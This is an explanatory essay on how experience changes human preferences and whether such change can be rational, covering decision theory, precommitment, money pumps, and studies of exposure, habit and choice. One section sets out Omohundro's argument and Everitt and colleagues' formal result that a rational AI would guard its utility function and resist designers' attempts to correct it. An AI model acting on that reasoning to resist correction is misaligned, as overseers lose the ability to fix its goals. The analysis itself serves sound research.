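# Preference plasticity: how experience changes what people want, and whether such change can be rational

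## What preferences are and what it means for one to change

Preference plasticity is the capacity of people's basic wants to change through experience. For example, a child who wants to become a firefighter may, thirty years later, want to be a tax accountant and would turn down a job in the fire service. Most adults have changed their tastes in food or music, and many have changed their minds about religion or whether to have children. Economists, philosophers and psychologists study such changes, as do some artificial intelligence researchers, who want to build machines that act on people's preferences and so need to know which preferences the machines should act on.

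The changes are puzzling because, under the usual theory of rational choice, a person should judge every option by what she wants now. If she expects an experience to change what she wants, she expects to later pursue things she now ranks lower, which is a loss by her present preferences. Yet people go to university or become parents knowing that they may come to want different things, and few would call them irrational.

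### Preference, utility and expected utility

A preference is a mental state of wanting one alternative more than another. Someone can want both tea and coffee but prefer coffee, and someone who wants them equally is indifferent. In *Preference Change*, a short philosophical introduction, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) treat some rules as part of what the word "preference" means. For example, nobody can prefer a physics course to a philosophy course and, at the same time, the philosophy course to the physics course.

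Two further rules are more contentious. Transitivity requires that a person who prefers Bowie to Britney Spears, and Britney Spears to the Bee Gees, also prefers Bowie to the Bee Gees. Completeness requires that, for any two alternatives, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. People break both rules, though breaking completeness hardly seems a fault, since nobody browsing a film service has ranked every film in the catalogue. Because preferences can be incomplete, a new one can form where there was none before, and existing ones can reverse.

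The word "preference" covers both a taste in ice cream and a conviction about prisons. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recommends this broader term over "values" because "values" invites assumptions about morality.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The order of the numbers is enough for a person who knows what each act will bring about, but a person who is uncertain also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another and how probable each one is. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) traces the standard method to the seventeenth-century philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who proposed averaging the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging an internal quantity, which he called utility, instead of money. In 1944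 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, such as transitivity, chooses as though she were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes.

Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the calculation with an application to a university. The applicant assigns 20 to making the effort and getting in, −10 to making the effort for nothing, and 0 to not applying. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the university would accept her. Then:

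- Expected utility of applying = (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × −10) = 8 − 6 = 2
- Expected utility of not applying = 0

So she should apply. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every number or adding five to each would not change the advice.

Now suppose that a month later she no longer wants to apply. She may have heard that competition is fierce and lowered her estimate to 30 per cent, which brings the expected utility of applying down to (0.3 × 20) + (0.7 × −10) = −1. Or her estimate may have stayed at 40 per cent while she came to want a place less, so that getting in is worth 12 to her instead of 20 and the expected utility is (0.4 × 12) + (0.6 × −10) = −1.2. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but the first is a change in what she believes, while the second looks like a change in what she wants. Even the second might be due to a change in belief, if she wanted the degree for the salary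 and has just read that graduates earn less than she thought.

### Derived and fundamental change

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of preference to sort out such cases. A derived preference is one a person holds because of other preferences and beliefs. The applicant, for example, wanted a degree because she wanted money and believed a degree would bring it. A fundamental preference does not depend on any other preference.

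The standard example of derived change is a choice between two lottery tickets. At first the chooser does not care which she gets. Then she learns that the winning number is on the left-hand ticket, and she wants that ticket very much. In Strohmaier and Messerli's figures, her probability that the left-hand ticket wins goes from 0.001 per cent to 99.999 per cent. She already gave the ticket the higher probability of winning if this number came up, and learning the number makes that her actual probability. She now prefers one ticket, but her desire to be rich rather than poor is as strong as it was before she heard the number. If she lost interest in money next week, she would stop wanting the ticket too, even without any news about the lottery.

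Strohmaier and Messerli compare this with the case of a sociable person who enjoys parties but loses her taste for company after a letter informs her that someone she loved has died. Like the lottery result, the letter gave her information, but the news is not evidence about parties. It does not show that they are duller than she thought, or that they fail to lead to something else she wants. It changed her preference causally, much as an illness might have, so the change is fundamental even though it began with her learning a fact.

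One could object that she only ever wanted enjoyment and has found out that parties no longer provide it. That description fits if she wanted company for the sake of enjoyment, but not if she simply liked being among people. It also leaves out how parties stopped being enjoyable to her. The letter caused that change rather than informing her of it, and the change had to happen before she could discover it. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker nonetheless took this kind of redescription very far, and held that fundamental tastes never change.

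Some versions of decision theory build more of the distinction between derived and fundamental changes into their mathematics than others do. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version, a person has utilities for consequences and expected utilities for acts. A change in her ranking of acts that comes only from new probabilities is derived, and a change in her ranking of consequences is fundamental. Richard Jeffrey's version has a single measure of desirability that applies to any proposition, such as that it will rain, that she applies, or that the university accepts her. The basic formula doesn't mark some of these desirabilities as more fundamental than others.

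Strohmaier and Messerli therefore look for the difference in the person's mind. They ask which of her preferences support others, and which she could cite to justify others. If someone keeps asking for her reasons, she will eventually be able to say only that she likes one thing more than another. One of their characters prefers the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. A second-hand copy of *Pippi Longstocking* that she loved as a child may have caused this preference, but she does not prefer the smell as a means to something else she wants. Explaining how a preference came about is therefore different from giving a reason for holding it.

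The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that there are fundamental preferences. The economist Ken Binmore had called a preference intrinsic if nothing a person could learn would change it, and Bradley replied that hardly any preference passes this test. People want wealth and good looks, but not if these would make others envious enough to kill them, and he argued that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli can accept this, because a preference that is fundamental in their sense only has to rest on no other preference while the person has it. The bereaved woman's love of company could therefore be fundamental even though it was open to change by new information.

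A more radical doubt would be that every preference rests on another. The chain of support would then have to be either infinite or circular. It cannot be infinite if preferences are states of a brain with finite storage. If it were circular, someone might prefer a career in philosophy to one in finance because they prefer thought to money, and prefer thought to money because they prefer the career in philosophy. This is odd as a justification but less clearly impossible as psychology, since wants may well support each other, so the argument against circles is weaker than the argument against infinite chains. That weakness matters little, because, as Strohmaier and Messerli note, someone who pictures the mind as a web of mutually dependent attitudes can still ask whether a given change in the web began with a belief or with a desire, and most of the questions about fundamental change can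 be restated in that form.

The same preference can be fundamental in one person and derived in another. One believer may obey God because she wants to do good and thinks that God commands it, while another does good because she wants to obey God and thinks the same. A preference can also be both fundamental and derived in the same person. A citizen may value democracy for itself and also because she thinks it curbs corruption. If she came to doubt that it does, she would have one less reason to prefer democracy but might still prefer it. Observers therefore often find it hard to tell how deep a change in someone's preferences has gone.

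### Mental states or patterns of choice

All this assumes that a preference is something in a person's head, but many economists have assumed otherwise. On the behaviourist view, statements about a person's preferences only summarize her choices. Under the usual version, called revealed preference, she strictly prefers A to B if and only if she never chooses B when A is available. This view is attractive because choices, unlike wants, can be observed.

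Strohmaier and Messerli defend the mentalist view, on which a preference is a mental state in a person's nervous system that helps cause what she does. Their main argument is that preferences are supposed to explain choices. People say that a woman plays Bowie rather than the Backstreet Boys because she prefers Bowie. If "she prefers Bowie" only means that she plays him when she could play the others, it doesn't explain her choice. But if attributing a lasting state to her explains and predicts what she plays, that is a reason to think the state exists.

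The difference matters when preferences change. A single choice cannot show whether the applicant who decided not to apply became less confident of getting in or came to want a place less. A behaviourist can partly answer this by collecting more choices, such as whether she would take a cash bet on being accepted. She would demand better odds than before if she had lost confidence, but not if she only wanted the place less. Savage could recover both a person's probabilities and her utilities from a rich enough set of such choices.

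But even the fullest record would contain only one pattern of choice before and another after. For a strict behaviourist, the switch between the patterns is the change of preference, so experience can't have caused the switch by altering something else in the person. He can look for events that tend to come before such switches, but he can't say that the letter destroyed the bereaved woman's taste for company and that she stays at home for that reason. It makes sense to ask how an experience changes a preference only if preferences are states with causes and effects of their own.

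Mentalists disagree about what kind of mental state a preference is. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks it is a judgement about which alternative is better, all things considered. Some doubt that people make such a judgement for every preference they have, and others tie preferences more closely to dispositions to choose. If Hausman is right, a change of preference resembles a change of mind, for which one might expect reasons, whereas on a dispositional account it is more like picking up or losing a habit.

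### Where anyone's preferences come from

Change creates preferences as well as altering existing ones. Russell points out that newborns lack the rich preferences of adults, which owe much to culture. Every adult with preferences about careers or music therefore once had none. Russell thinks children probably acquire preferences in part through a process resembling inverse reinforcement learning, an AI technique for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. A child would watch the people around her, infer the wants that explain their behaviour, and adopt those wants herself. He adds that this would give cultures some independence from the dopamine-based reward system that all humans share. He offers this account as a conjecture, without citing evidence, but the point about newborns does not depend on it.

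That point weakens one natural defence of judging everything by present preferences, that they are the person's own in a way later ones would not be. Her present preferences also came from earlier changes, most of which she did not choose. The point does not show that changing is rational. An infant who comes to like music had no contrary preference beforehand and did not decide to change. The puzzle arises for someone who already has preferences and can see that an experience may replace them.

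Russell writes that it is hard to explain how changes in preference "can be made rationally", because they make one's future self "less likely to satisfy one's present preferences about the future". He means preferences over complete futures, with probabilities attached. A woman of thirty thus already prefers some ways for her life to go at fifty. But her later self will make the choices at fifty, and if that self wants something else, she is less likely to carry out the plans she made at thirty.

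Russell came to the subject through his own proposal that machines should pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what these are. Building such a machine requires deciding whether it should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* separates the philosophical problem of how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change from the practical problem of ensuring that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. According to Rohin Shah's summary, Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) suggests that a machine might handle the philosophical problem by learning people's preferences about which processes of preference change are acceptable, and following those. Philosophers call a preference about which preferences to have a higher-order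 preference. Newborns lack higher-order preferences too, so whatever authority these preferences have cannot come from having been there first.

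## Why present preferences seem to forbid changing them

Russell's worry was that a person whose preferences change becomes less likely to bring about what she wants now. Behind it lies an argument with four premises:

1. A person should judge a choice only by the preferences she has when she makes it. This is the present-preference rule.
2. Those preferences cover her whole future, including years in which she will want something else.
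3. If her preferences change, her later self will act on the new ones.
4. By her present preferences, a later self with different preferences will choose no better than one who still shares them, and will often choose worse.

She should therefore avoid any experience that would change her fundamental preferences, unless it brings her something she now wants enough to make up for the loss.

The fourth premise is close to a mathematical truth. Suppose two later selves have the same options and the same information, but only one still has the present preferences. She picks the option that ranks highest by them. The other may pick the same option, in which case nothing is lost, or a different one, which can't rank higher by the present preferences. The two selves need the same information because an experience that changes what people want usually teaches them something as well, and a better-informed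 self might choose better even by the present preferences. The argument concerns only the effect of changing preferences, apart from the learning.

A musician values a life in music at 10 and a life in banking at 4. A bank offers her a job for a year, and she expects that the year would permanently reverse these values. If she accepts, she will want to stay in banking afterwards, which by her present values is 6 worse than staying in music. By those values, the year is worth taking only if it brings her more than 6, in salary or anything else she now cares about. If she thought the year had only a 50 per cent chance of changing her, the expected loss would be 3, so the year would have to bring her more than 3.

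The present-preference rule doesn't count ratings from her later scale. It therefore rules out the reply that she loses nothing because she ends up with a life she values at 10 either way, since the second 10 comes from that scale. The reply also assumes that a 10 means as much on both scales, which the example doesn't guarantee.

### Omohundro's argument and its formal version

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the same reasoning to machines. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, he argued that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would protect its utility function. He imagined a machine that loves books and meets an arsonist who might give it the goal of burning them. If the machine can foresee that the new goal would make it work against its present one, its present goal gives it a reason to resist. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013)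 adds the example of a chess robot that would resist being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro had ten minutes and gave only the outline of the argument. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned it into mathematics. In one of their models, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it does something in the world and also chooses which utility function it will have at the next step, with the option of keeping the one it has. The utility of a step runs from 0 to 1, and each step into the future counts for less by a constant factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1. They compare three ways of evaluating the future:

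- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. Its best policy is to switch to a utility function that gives 1 to everything. The total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever happens in the world.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself. It is indifferent to such changes and may make a ruinous one by accident.
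- A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts that its later self will act on the new one.

The musician could reason in any of these ways. As a hedonist, she would see a 10 with or without the year at the bank, and would most like a drug that made her give every life the top score. As an ignorant agent, she would take the job for a small bonus, expecting to return to music, but wouldn't return. Only a realistic agent would compare 10 with 4 plus whatever the year brings.

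In simplified notation, a realistic agent gives an act the value

E[ u_now(what happens next) + γ × V_now(what the later self then does) ],

where E stands for the expected value and V_now is the value of the rest of the future by the present utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent who maximises this will only ever turn into versions of itself that act equally well by the original utility function. Suppose it switched to a version that would act worse, by that standard, after some observation. Keeping the old version would have been at least as good after every observation and strictly better after this one. The agent gives every observation some probability, so keeping the old version had the higher expected value, and an optimal agent would not have switched. Repeating the reasoning step by step covers all later versions. The agent may still make harmless changes, such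 as rewriting its code to run faster.

The theorem shows that an agent will not change for the worse by its own standards if it judges the future by its present preferences and has accurate foresight. It does not show that anyone ought to judge the future this way, because Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its initial utility function. They call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by that measure.

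They also point out that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. Similarly, a person who followed the rule strictly would protect a bad preference from childhood unless she wanted to be rid of it.

### Binding the later self

Sometimes a change in preferences is coming anyway, or the experience that causes it is worth having for other reasons. A person judging by her present preferences should then try to stop her later self from acting on the new ones. The musician could sign a contract that obliges her to return to music after the year at the bank. On her present scale, she would end up with a life worth 10 instead of 4, so she should be willing to give up anything worth less than 6 for the contract.

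Economists call this precommitment. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) opens with the lines of the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses asks his crew to tie him up before they sail past the Sirens, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz was writing about saving. He assumed that people give a pleasure less weight the further off it is, and asked when they would stick to their plans.

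Suppose a woman divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until she gets it. She can have a reward worth 6 in ten days or one worth 10 in twelve. Today the smaller reward counts for 6/11, about 0.55, and the larger for 10/13, about 0.77, so she plans to wait for the larger. Ten days later the smaller reward is available at once and counts for 6, while the larger is two days away and counts for 10/3, about 3.3. She takes the smaller one, though she has learnt nothing new. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew such a reversal as two crossing curves in *Rationality and Time* (1984).

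Strotz proved that people are sure to keep to their plans only if they discount future pleasures by the same proportion for each unit of delay. If each day of delay reduced a reward's value by 10 per cent, the larger reward would be worth 8.1 on the day when the smaller one was worth 6, and it would also be worth more on every earlier day.

Strotz's "spendthrift" is someone who doesn't notice that she keeps abandoning her plans. Someone who does notice has two strategies. She can precommit, by removing later options or arranging a penalty for taking them. Strotz, for example, had his university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest. The other strategy is to plan consistently, which means choosing the best plan among those she will follow. A musician who can't get a binding contract would plan consistently by turning the bank down, unless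 the year brought her more than 6. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond extended this analysis in a paper on changing tastes.

Precommitment looks so attractive that Strotz thought its rarity needed explaining. He attributed it to people's uncertainty about what they will want and what opportunities they will have, and to their willingness to pay to keep their options open. The musician's contract would look much less attractive if she were unsure how the year would affect her.

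Ulysses is an easy case because almost everyone sides with the man who gave the order over the man tied to the mast. Schelling, in *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, lists similar cases, such as panic, stage fright and spending binges, in which a person would choose differently if he could decide beforehand. Few people would trust the judgement of someone in a panic. Parfit (1973) gives a harder case in *Later selves and moral principles*. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to consent.

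The older man is calm and in his right mind, so he could normally release his wife from a promise she made to him. But she may feel that she made it to the young man she married, and that the cynic now asking her to break it is someone else, a later self who has no right to release her. Parfit thought this view made sense if a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections, such as memory and character, which can weaken by degrees.

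*Parfit and the Russians* objects that this reasoning undermines itself. If one self can't release people from promises made to another self, then one self can't make commitments on behalf of another either, which is what the young man was trying to do with his older self's inheritance. Parfit himself had allowed that it was plausible to say "I can only bind my present self." One could answer that the promise binds the wife and not the older man, but he still loses the land.

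The present-preference rule doesn't settle the dispute either. By that rule, the young man should sign the document and the older man should try to get out of it. Each is right by his own preferences, so the wife has to decide between them on some other ground. The numbers don't settle it either, because a reversal from 10 and 4 to 4 and 10 could describe a musician whose employer has worn her down or one who has grown up. Spohn makes this complaint about economists' models in general in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*. He gives two stories that fit the same model of a foreseen change and argues that different strategies are reasonable in each.

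### What a trader can gain from a foreseeable change

Someone who knows that a person's preferences will reverse can profit from the change. Suppose an agency sells the musician a contract that obliges her to return to music after the year at the bank, and then, when the year ends, sells her a release from it. She buys both willingly and ends up in banking, as she would have without the agency, but she has paid two fees. Someone whose preferences kept reversing would pay each time. Philosophers call a person who can repeatedly lose money this way a money pump.

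If the musician foresees this, she won't buy a contract that she can later pay to get out of. But she may well pay for one with no way out, only because she can't trust her later self to return to music. That is a loss too. If the contract costs 1, she spends the year at the bank, returns to music and is poorer by 1. She could have had the same life and kept the money by going back to music when the year was over, without a contract. Both her earlier and later selves would rather be a musician with the money than a musician without it.

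In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2021) imagines an everyday case in which he wants five minutes on social media at one o'clock but knows that he will want thirty once he logs on. At one o'clock he ranks five minutes first, no minutes second and thirty minutes last. If he ignores the coming change, he logs on and stays for thirty. If he takes it into account, he doesn't log on. He can also pay for an app that cuts him off after five minutes. None of these options gives him five minutes without paying, although that is possible in principle and is what he wants most at one o'clock.

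Philosophers have used losses of this kind as evidence of irrationality. *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books* explains that such an argument tries to show that anyone who breaks a certain rule will, in some situation, act to his own guaranteed disadvantage, even against a bookie who knows no more than he does. The best-known target is intransitivity, since a person whose preferences at a single time run in a circle would pay for a series of trades that leaves him with what he had at the start. In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, Levi denied that the argument proves even intransitive preferences irrational, while *Money-Pump Arguments* defends it against the objections that foresight or resolve would prevent the loss.

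Whoever is right about intransitivity, the argument doesn't carry over easily to preferences that change. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor points out that money pumps assume preferences stay the same between trades, or at most vary in some specified way. Otherwise, the loss doesn't show that the person's preferences conflicted at any one time. A dealer who sells a piano to a woman and buys it back cheaply from her heirs also makes a profit, and nobody concludes that the family is irrational. Some philosophers hold that every basic requirement of rationality concerns a person at a single time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* discusses this view as time-slice rationality. On that view, the musician who pays the agency twice has made no mistake, though she has been unlucky in her preferences.

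In *Exploitable Preference Changes* (2009), Edward McClennen argued that money pumps work only on people who use backward induction, which means predicting the last choice first and fitting the earlier ones to it. The musician buys her contract because she reasons this way. If she could resolve to return to music and keep that resolution, she would not need a contract. Pettigrew objects that a person who always kept to such plans could make one for her whole life as soon as she was able to, and would then never act on a new preference again. That seems worse than paying a fee. So the trades show that a foreseeable reversal can be expensive, which gives the earlier self one more reason to avoid it, but they do not show that the reversal is irrational.

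### Exceptions that the argument allows

A person can accept all four premises and still have good reason to change their preferences. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases by making two assumptions that do not hold for people. They assume that the world does not respond to an agent's choice of utility function, and that the agent's utility function does not depend on which utility functions the agent has.

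Having a particular preference often brings rewards. *Rational agents have universal drives* gives the example of a very poor system that accepts payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. Omohundro also mentions a subtler case, which he credits to Carl Shulman. A system that comes to value revenge, even when taking revenge harms it, may deter opponents from attacking if it lets them see this. In both cases the new preference serves the old ones, as it would for the musician if the bank paid her enough.

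People also want some things only for as long as the desire lasts. A thirsty man wants water, but he wouldn't mind if his thirst went away. If the musician wants to play only for as long as she enjoys playing, she loses little by giving it up after she has stopped caring. Her figure of 4 may then have been a mistake, because she was picturing herself in the bank still longing to play. A binding contract could even harm her by keeping her in an orchestra after she had stopped loving music. The young Russian, however, wants the peasants to have the land whether or not he still cares about them when the time comes, so the argument applies fully to him.

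People also have preferences about their own preferences. The musician may be tired of caring so much about applause and wish that a steady job could satisfy her. The reversal then has value to her in itself, and if that value is more than 6, she should go to the bank even for no pay. For machines, Omohundro could find only an artificial counterpart, a system whose utility is the length of time its stored utility function equals zero. Such a system would do best by setting that function to zero. He thought nobody was likely to want to build one, but people often wish they wanted something else.

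### Where the competing answers disagree with it

Many philosophers think the argument forbids too much even with these exceptions, but they differ over which premise to give up. Some reject the present-preference rule, including Pettigrew, who proposes that each self should decide by a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves. Anyone who counts a person's later approval as a reason for changing also gives up the rule. Those who appeal to higher-order preferences stay closer to it, since the person may still decide by what she wants now, but with her preferences about preferences overruling the rest.

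Others deny that the later self will act on new preferences. Stigler and Becker, for example, held that fundamental preferences don't change. Pettigrew illustrates their view with a man who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety, but at both ages wants whatever gives him the most physical pleasure. But Pettigrew finds it hard to say what preference stays constant when someone adopts a child and comes to love family life. In cases of temptation, some philosophers say that the new desire doesn't come from the person's true self and so has no authority. McClennen's resolute chooser may have new preferences, but she keeps to her plan anyway.

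Present preferences also may not extend over the whole future. Insofar as a person wants something only on the condition that she will still want it, her present wants give little guidance about years in which she will want something else. And the claim that a changed self chooses no better fails if the change comes with knowledge that the earlier self lacked. The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a more basic difficulty about what she calls transformative experiences, which teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change their core preferences. If a year in a bank were such an experience, the musician might be unable to know beforehand that a life in banking was worth 4 to her, and without that number she could not work out how much she would lose by spending the year there.

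## How experience changes what people want

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people. When someone's behaviour changes, they argued, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, understood broadly enough to include the effects of information and practice. The musician who spends a year at a bank and then wants to stay there seems to have changed her preferences. On this view, the year made her good at banking and left her out of practice at music, so an hour in the office now brings her more of what she always wanted, and an hour of playing brings her less.

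They admitted that they could not prove this and offered it as a working assumption, which economists should judge by how much behaviour it explains. They complained that colleagues who appealed to changing tastes usually did so only because they had no other explanation.

### Music, heroin and fashion

In their theory, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they really want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. A listener, for example, produces "music appreciation":

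M = f(t, S)

Here t is the time she spends on music and S is her "music capital", a stock of skill that she builds through education and earlier listening. The more capital she has, the more appreciation she gets from each hour. If an hour gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener three, the experienced listener needs only twenty minutes per unit. The economist Alfred Marshall had written that a man's taste for good music is likely to grow the more he hears. Stigler and Becker replied that his taste stays the same, but each unit of appreciation takes him less time, so he consumes more of it.

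Heroin has the opposite effect. It produces euphoria, but each experience of euphoria reduces the capital that the user needs to produce more, so euphoria gets more expensive. Whether he then takes more or less heroin depends on how far he cuts back on euphoria. Suppose he used to get 20 units of euphoria a week from two doses, and each dose now yields five units instead of ten. If he cuts back only to 16 units, he needs 3.2 doses, so he takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, with the same tastes as before. If he cuts back to 8 units, he needs only 1.6 doses and his use falls. Stigler and Becker therefore thought that people become addicted to heroin because their demand for euphoria responds so little to its price, whereas the usual view is that addiction makes them insensitive to the price.

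Stigler and Becker suggested that even changes in fashion, which can make the same jacket go from desirable to embarrassing, need not be changes in taste. In their account, people buy fashionable clothes for social distinction, which comes from being quick to adopt what others will soon approve of. A person's distinction is the sum of what her social environment gives her and what she contributes herself. When other people buy the new style, her environment gives her less, so she has to buy it too just to keep the distinction she had. This would explain why there are fashions in clothes but not in car pistons, which nobody sees, and why fashion matters more in furniture than in housing, which is expensive to replace.

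The fashion example fits the division between derived and fundamental preferences well. The buyer wants distinction throughout, and her preference for a particular jacket depends on her beliefs about what will bring it. The music example fits less well, because the listener need not have learnt any facts about music. She has become better at listening, which changes her abilities but not obviously her beliefs or fundamental preferences.

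### What it costs to keep tastes fixed

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, replied that the assumptions needed to treat tastes as fixed may be as arbitrary as the changes of taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence. One example is "euphoric capital", which nobody has observed directly. The main sign that it has fallen is the same rise in heroin use that the fall is supposed to explain. The theory does make testable predictions, such as that a tax on heroin would reduce addicts' use only slightly, but the same prediction follows if heroin simply makes people crave it.

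Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, criticise a more general strategy, which is to describe the options so finely that every apparent change of taste becomes a response to new information. They object that information would have to change preferences in ways that often don't match how people behave:

- A person who learns by the standard rules of probability must already have given some probability to everything she later discovers. She could not have been unaware of it.
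- Learning rules possibilities out for good. It therefore can't easily explain someone who keeps switching between two preferences as her surroundings change.
- Someone whose preferences change only through information has no need to protect himself from his later choices. Yet a man fighting alcoholism may refuse to enter a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he will want to drink.

The strategy also makes the theory less simple. To keep the assumption of fixed tastes, it assumes that people have beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described outcomes, which Dietrich and List find psychologically implausible. In their own model, preferences change when different properties of the options become salient.

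Stigler and Becker can answer part of this, because they rely on capital as well as information. Music capital can grow, decay and grow again, so a listener could go back and forth without unlearning anything. The man outside the bar is harder for them to explain, because he knows what wine tastes like and his stock of capital is the same inside the bar as outside.

There is also a physical reason to doubt that tastes never change. If preferences are states of the nervous system, then drugs, puberty or a brain injury could alter them directly. Still, Stigler and Becker set a useful challenge. Before concluding that an experience changed someone's fundamental preferences, a researcher has to rule out that it only gave the person information or skill. Few experiments on preference change were designed to do this.

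### Repeated exposure

People often come to like something just because they have encountered it several times, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words up to 25 times each, told them the words were Turkish adjectives, and asked them to guess how good or bad the meanings were. The more often they had seen a word, the better the meaning they guessed.

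*Listen, Learn, Like!* tested the effect with music. Twenty-one listeners rated melodies that they had heard 0, 2, 8 or 32 times. They liked the melodies they had heard 32 times significantly more than the new ones, but hearing a melody 2 or 8 times made no significant difference. The overall effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), so this experiment is weak evidence on its own.

The effect also has limits. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015), people smelled the same odours in several sessions. All the odours became more familiar, but only the neutral and mildly pleasant ones became more pleasant. The very pleasant ones may already have been near the top of the scale, but that can't explain why the unpleasant ones didn't improve. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* found no exposure effect for portraits in an experiment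 with 24 participants. According to *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, the effect seems to be weaker for paintings in general, though most of the studies of paintings left no delay between the first and second viewing.

Repeated exposure can make people like something more, but too much can undo the effect. *Headlines win elections*, a study of how seeing invented news affects votes, notes that about ten presentations reliably increase liking, while thirty or more can reduce it for some kinds of material. The study used 40 presentations so that a later reversal could not undermine its result, and it still found an effect on voting.

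It is hard to say whether exposure changes anything fundamental. One theory is that people learn a thing is harmless, then get bored with it if they see it too often, in which case the change comes from information. Another is that familiar things are easier to perceive and this ease is itself pleasant, which would be a more direct effect on what people like. *Exposure Is Not Enough* found the effect when people were aware of what they saw, but not when they saw it for equally long without awareness. This counts against the idea that exposure works best unnoticed, but awareness could be necessary under either theory.

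Learning is an especially plausible explanation for Zajonc's results with words, because common words tend to have pleasant meanings and his participants may have guessed that the words they saw often did too. Voters could also take frequent headlines as a sign that a candidate is important. Melodies and odours are better evidence that tastes change, since people were rating the experience itself. But someone who has heard a melody 32 times can also follow it better, and Stigler and Becker would call that ability music capital.

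### Habit

People also get used to what they have. Economists often model this by letting past consumption set a reference level, against which a person judges her present consumption. A simple version is:

utility now = u(c − a × h)

next month's h = λ × c + (1 − λ) × h

Here c is what she consumes this month, h is the reference level, and a is the strength of the habit. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly the reference level adjusts to what she consumes.

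Suppose a and λ are both 0.5, and a woman has spent 100 a month for so long that her reference level is also 100. Her utility depends on 100 − 50 = 50. After a pay rise she spends 140, and in the first month the figure is 140 − 50 = 90. Her reference level then rises to 120 and the figure falls to 80, then to 75, and eventually to 70. If she later has to go back to spending 100, the figure will at first be 100 − 70 = 30, although it was 50 when she spent the same amount before the pay rise.

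In the music example, past listening makes each hour of music more productive, whereas in this formula the woman's past spending raises the standard that her current spending has to meet. The formula doesn't settle whether her fundamental preferences have changed. If she is ranking this month's budgets, she now needs more to be equally satisfied. If she is ranking whole histories of spending, the same formula ranks them all, and only her position in her history has changed. An economist who wants to keep tastes fixed can choose the second description.

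The evidence for the formula depends heavily on the kind of data used. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Havranek, Rusnak and Sokolova collected 597 estimates of the strength of habit from 81 studies. The estimates averaged 0.4 overall, 0.6 in studies of whole economies and 0.1 in studies of individual households. Habit may therefore be much weaker in people's own spending than in national figures, which many other things also affect.

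Experiments can show more directly that doing something leads people to do more of it. In a study published in 2009, Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy paid some students $100 to go to a gym eight times in a month. After the payments stopped, these students kept exercising more than a control group, and the whole increase came from those who had not gone regularly before. They may have acquired a taste for exercise, but they may also have found the gym nicer than they expected or become fit enough for exercise to hurt less. The experiment therefore can't separate a new preference from new information or skill.

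### Choosing between options

The psychologist Jack Brehm (1956) tested whether choosing something makes people like it more. He asked women students to rate household products such as a toaster and a desk lamp, let each student choose one of two products to keep, and then had her rate them all again. Ratings of the chosen product tended to rise and ratings of the rejected one to fall, especially if the student had first rated the two similarly. Brehm thought that a difficult choice leaves people uncomfortable about what they gave up, and that they reduce this discomfort by changing their opinions of the options.

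More than fifty years later, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that his method could find such a change even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose a woman likes the toaster at 6 and the lamp at 4, and always will. Her first ratings are slightly off, and she gives both a 5. She chooses the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates the products again, this time accurately, the toaster goes up by one and the lamp goes down by one. The errors don't cancel out across participants, because the experimenter has picked pairs with similar first ratings, and each woman's choice shows which product she really prefers.

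To demonstrate the problem, Chen and Risen had people rate the options twice before choosing. Ratings of the options people later chose still rose between the first rating and the second, before the choice could have had any effect. Brehm's results, and those of many later studies that copied his design, therefore don't show by themselves that choosing changes preferences.

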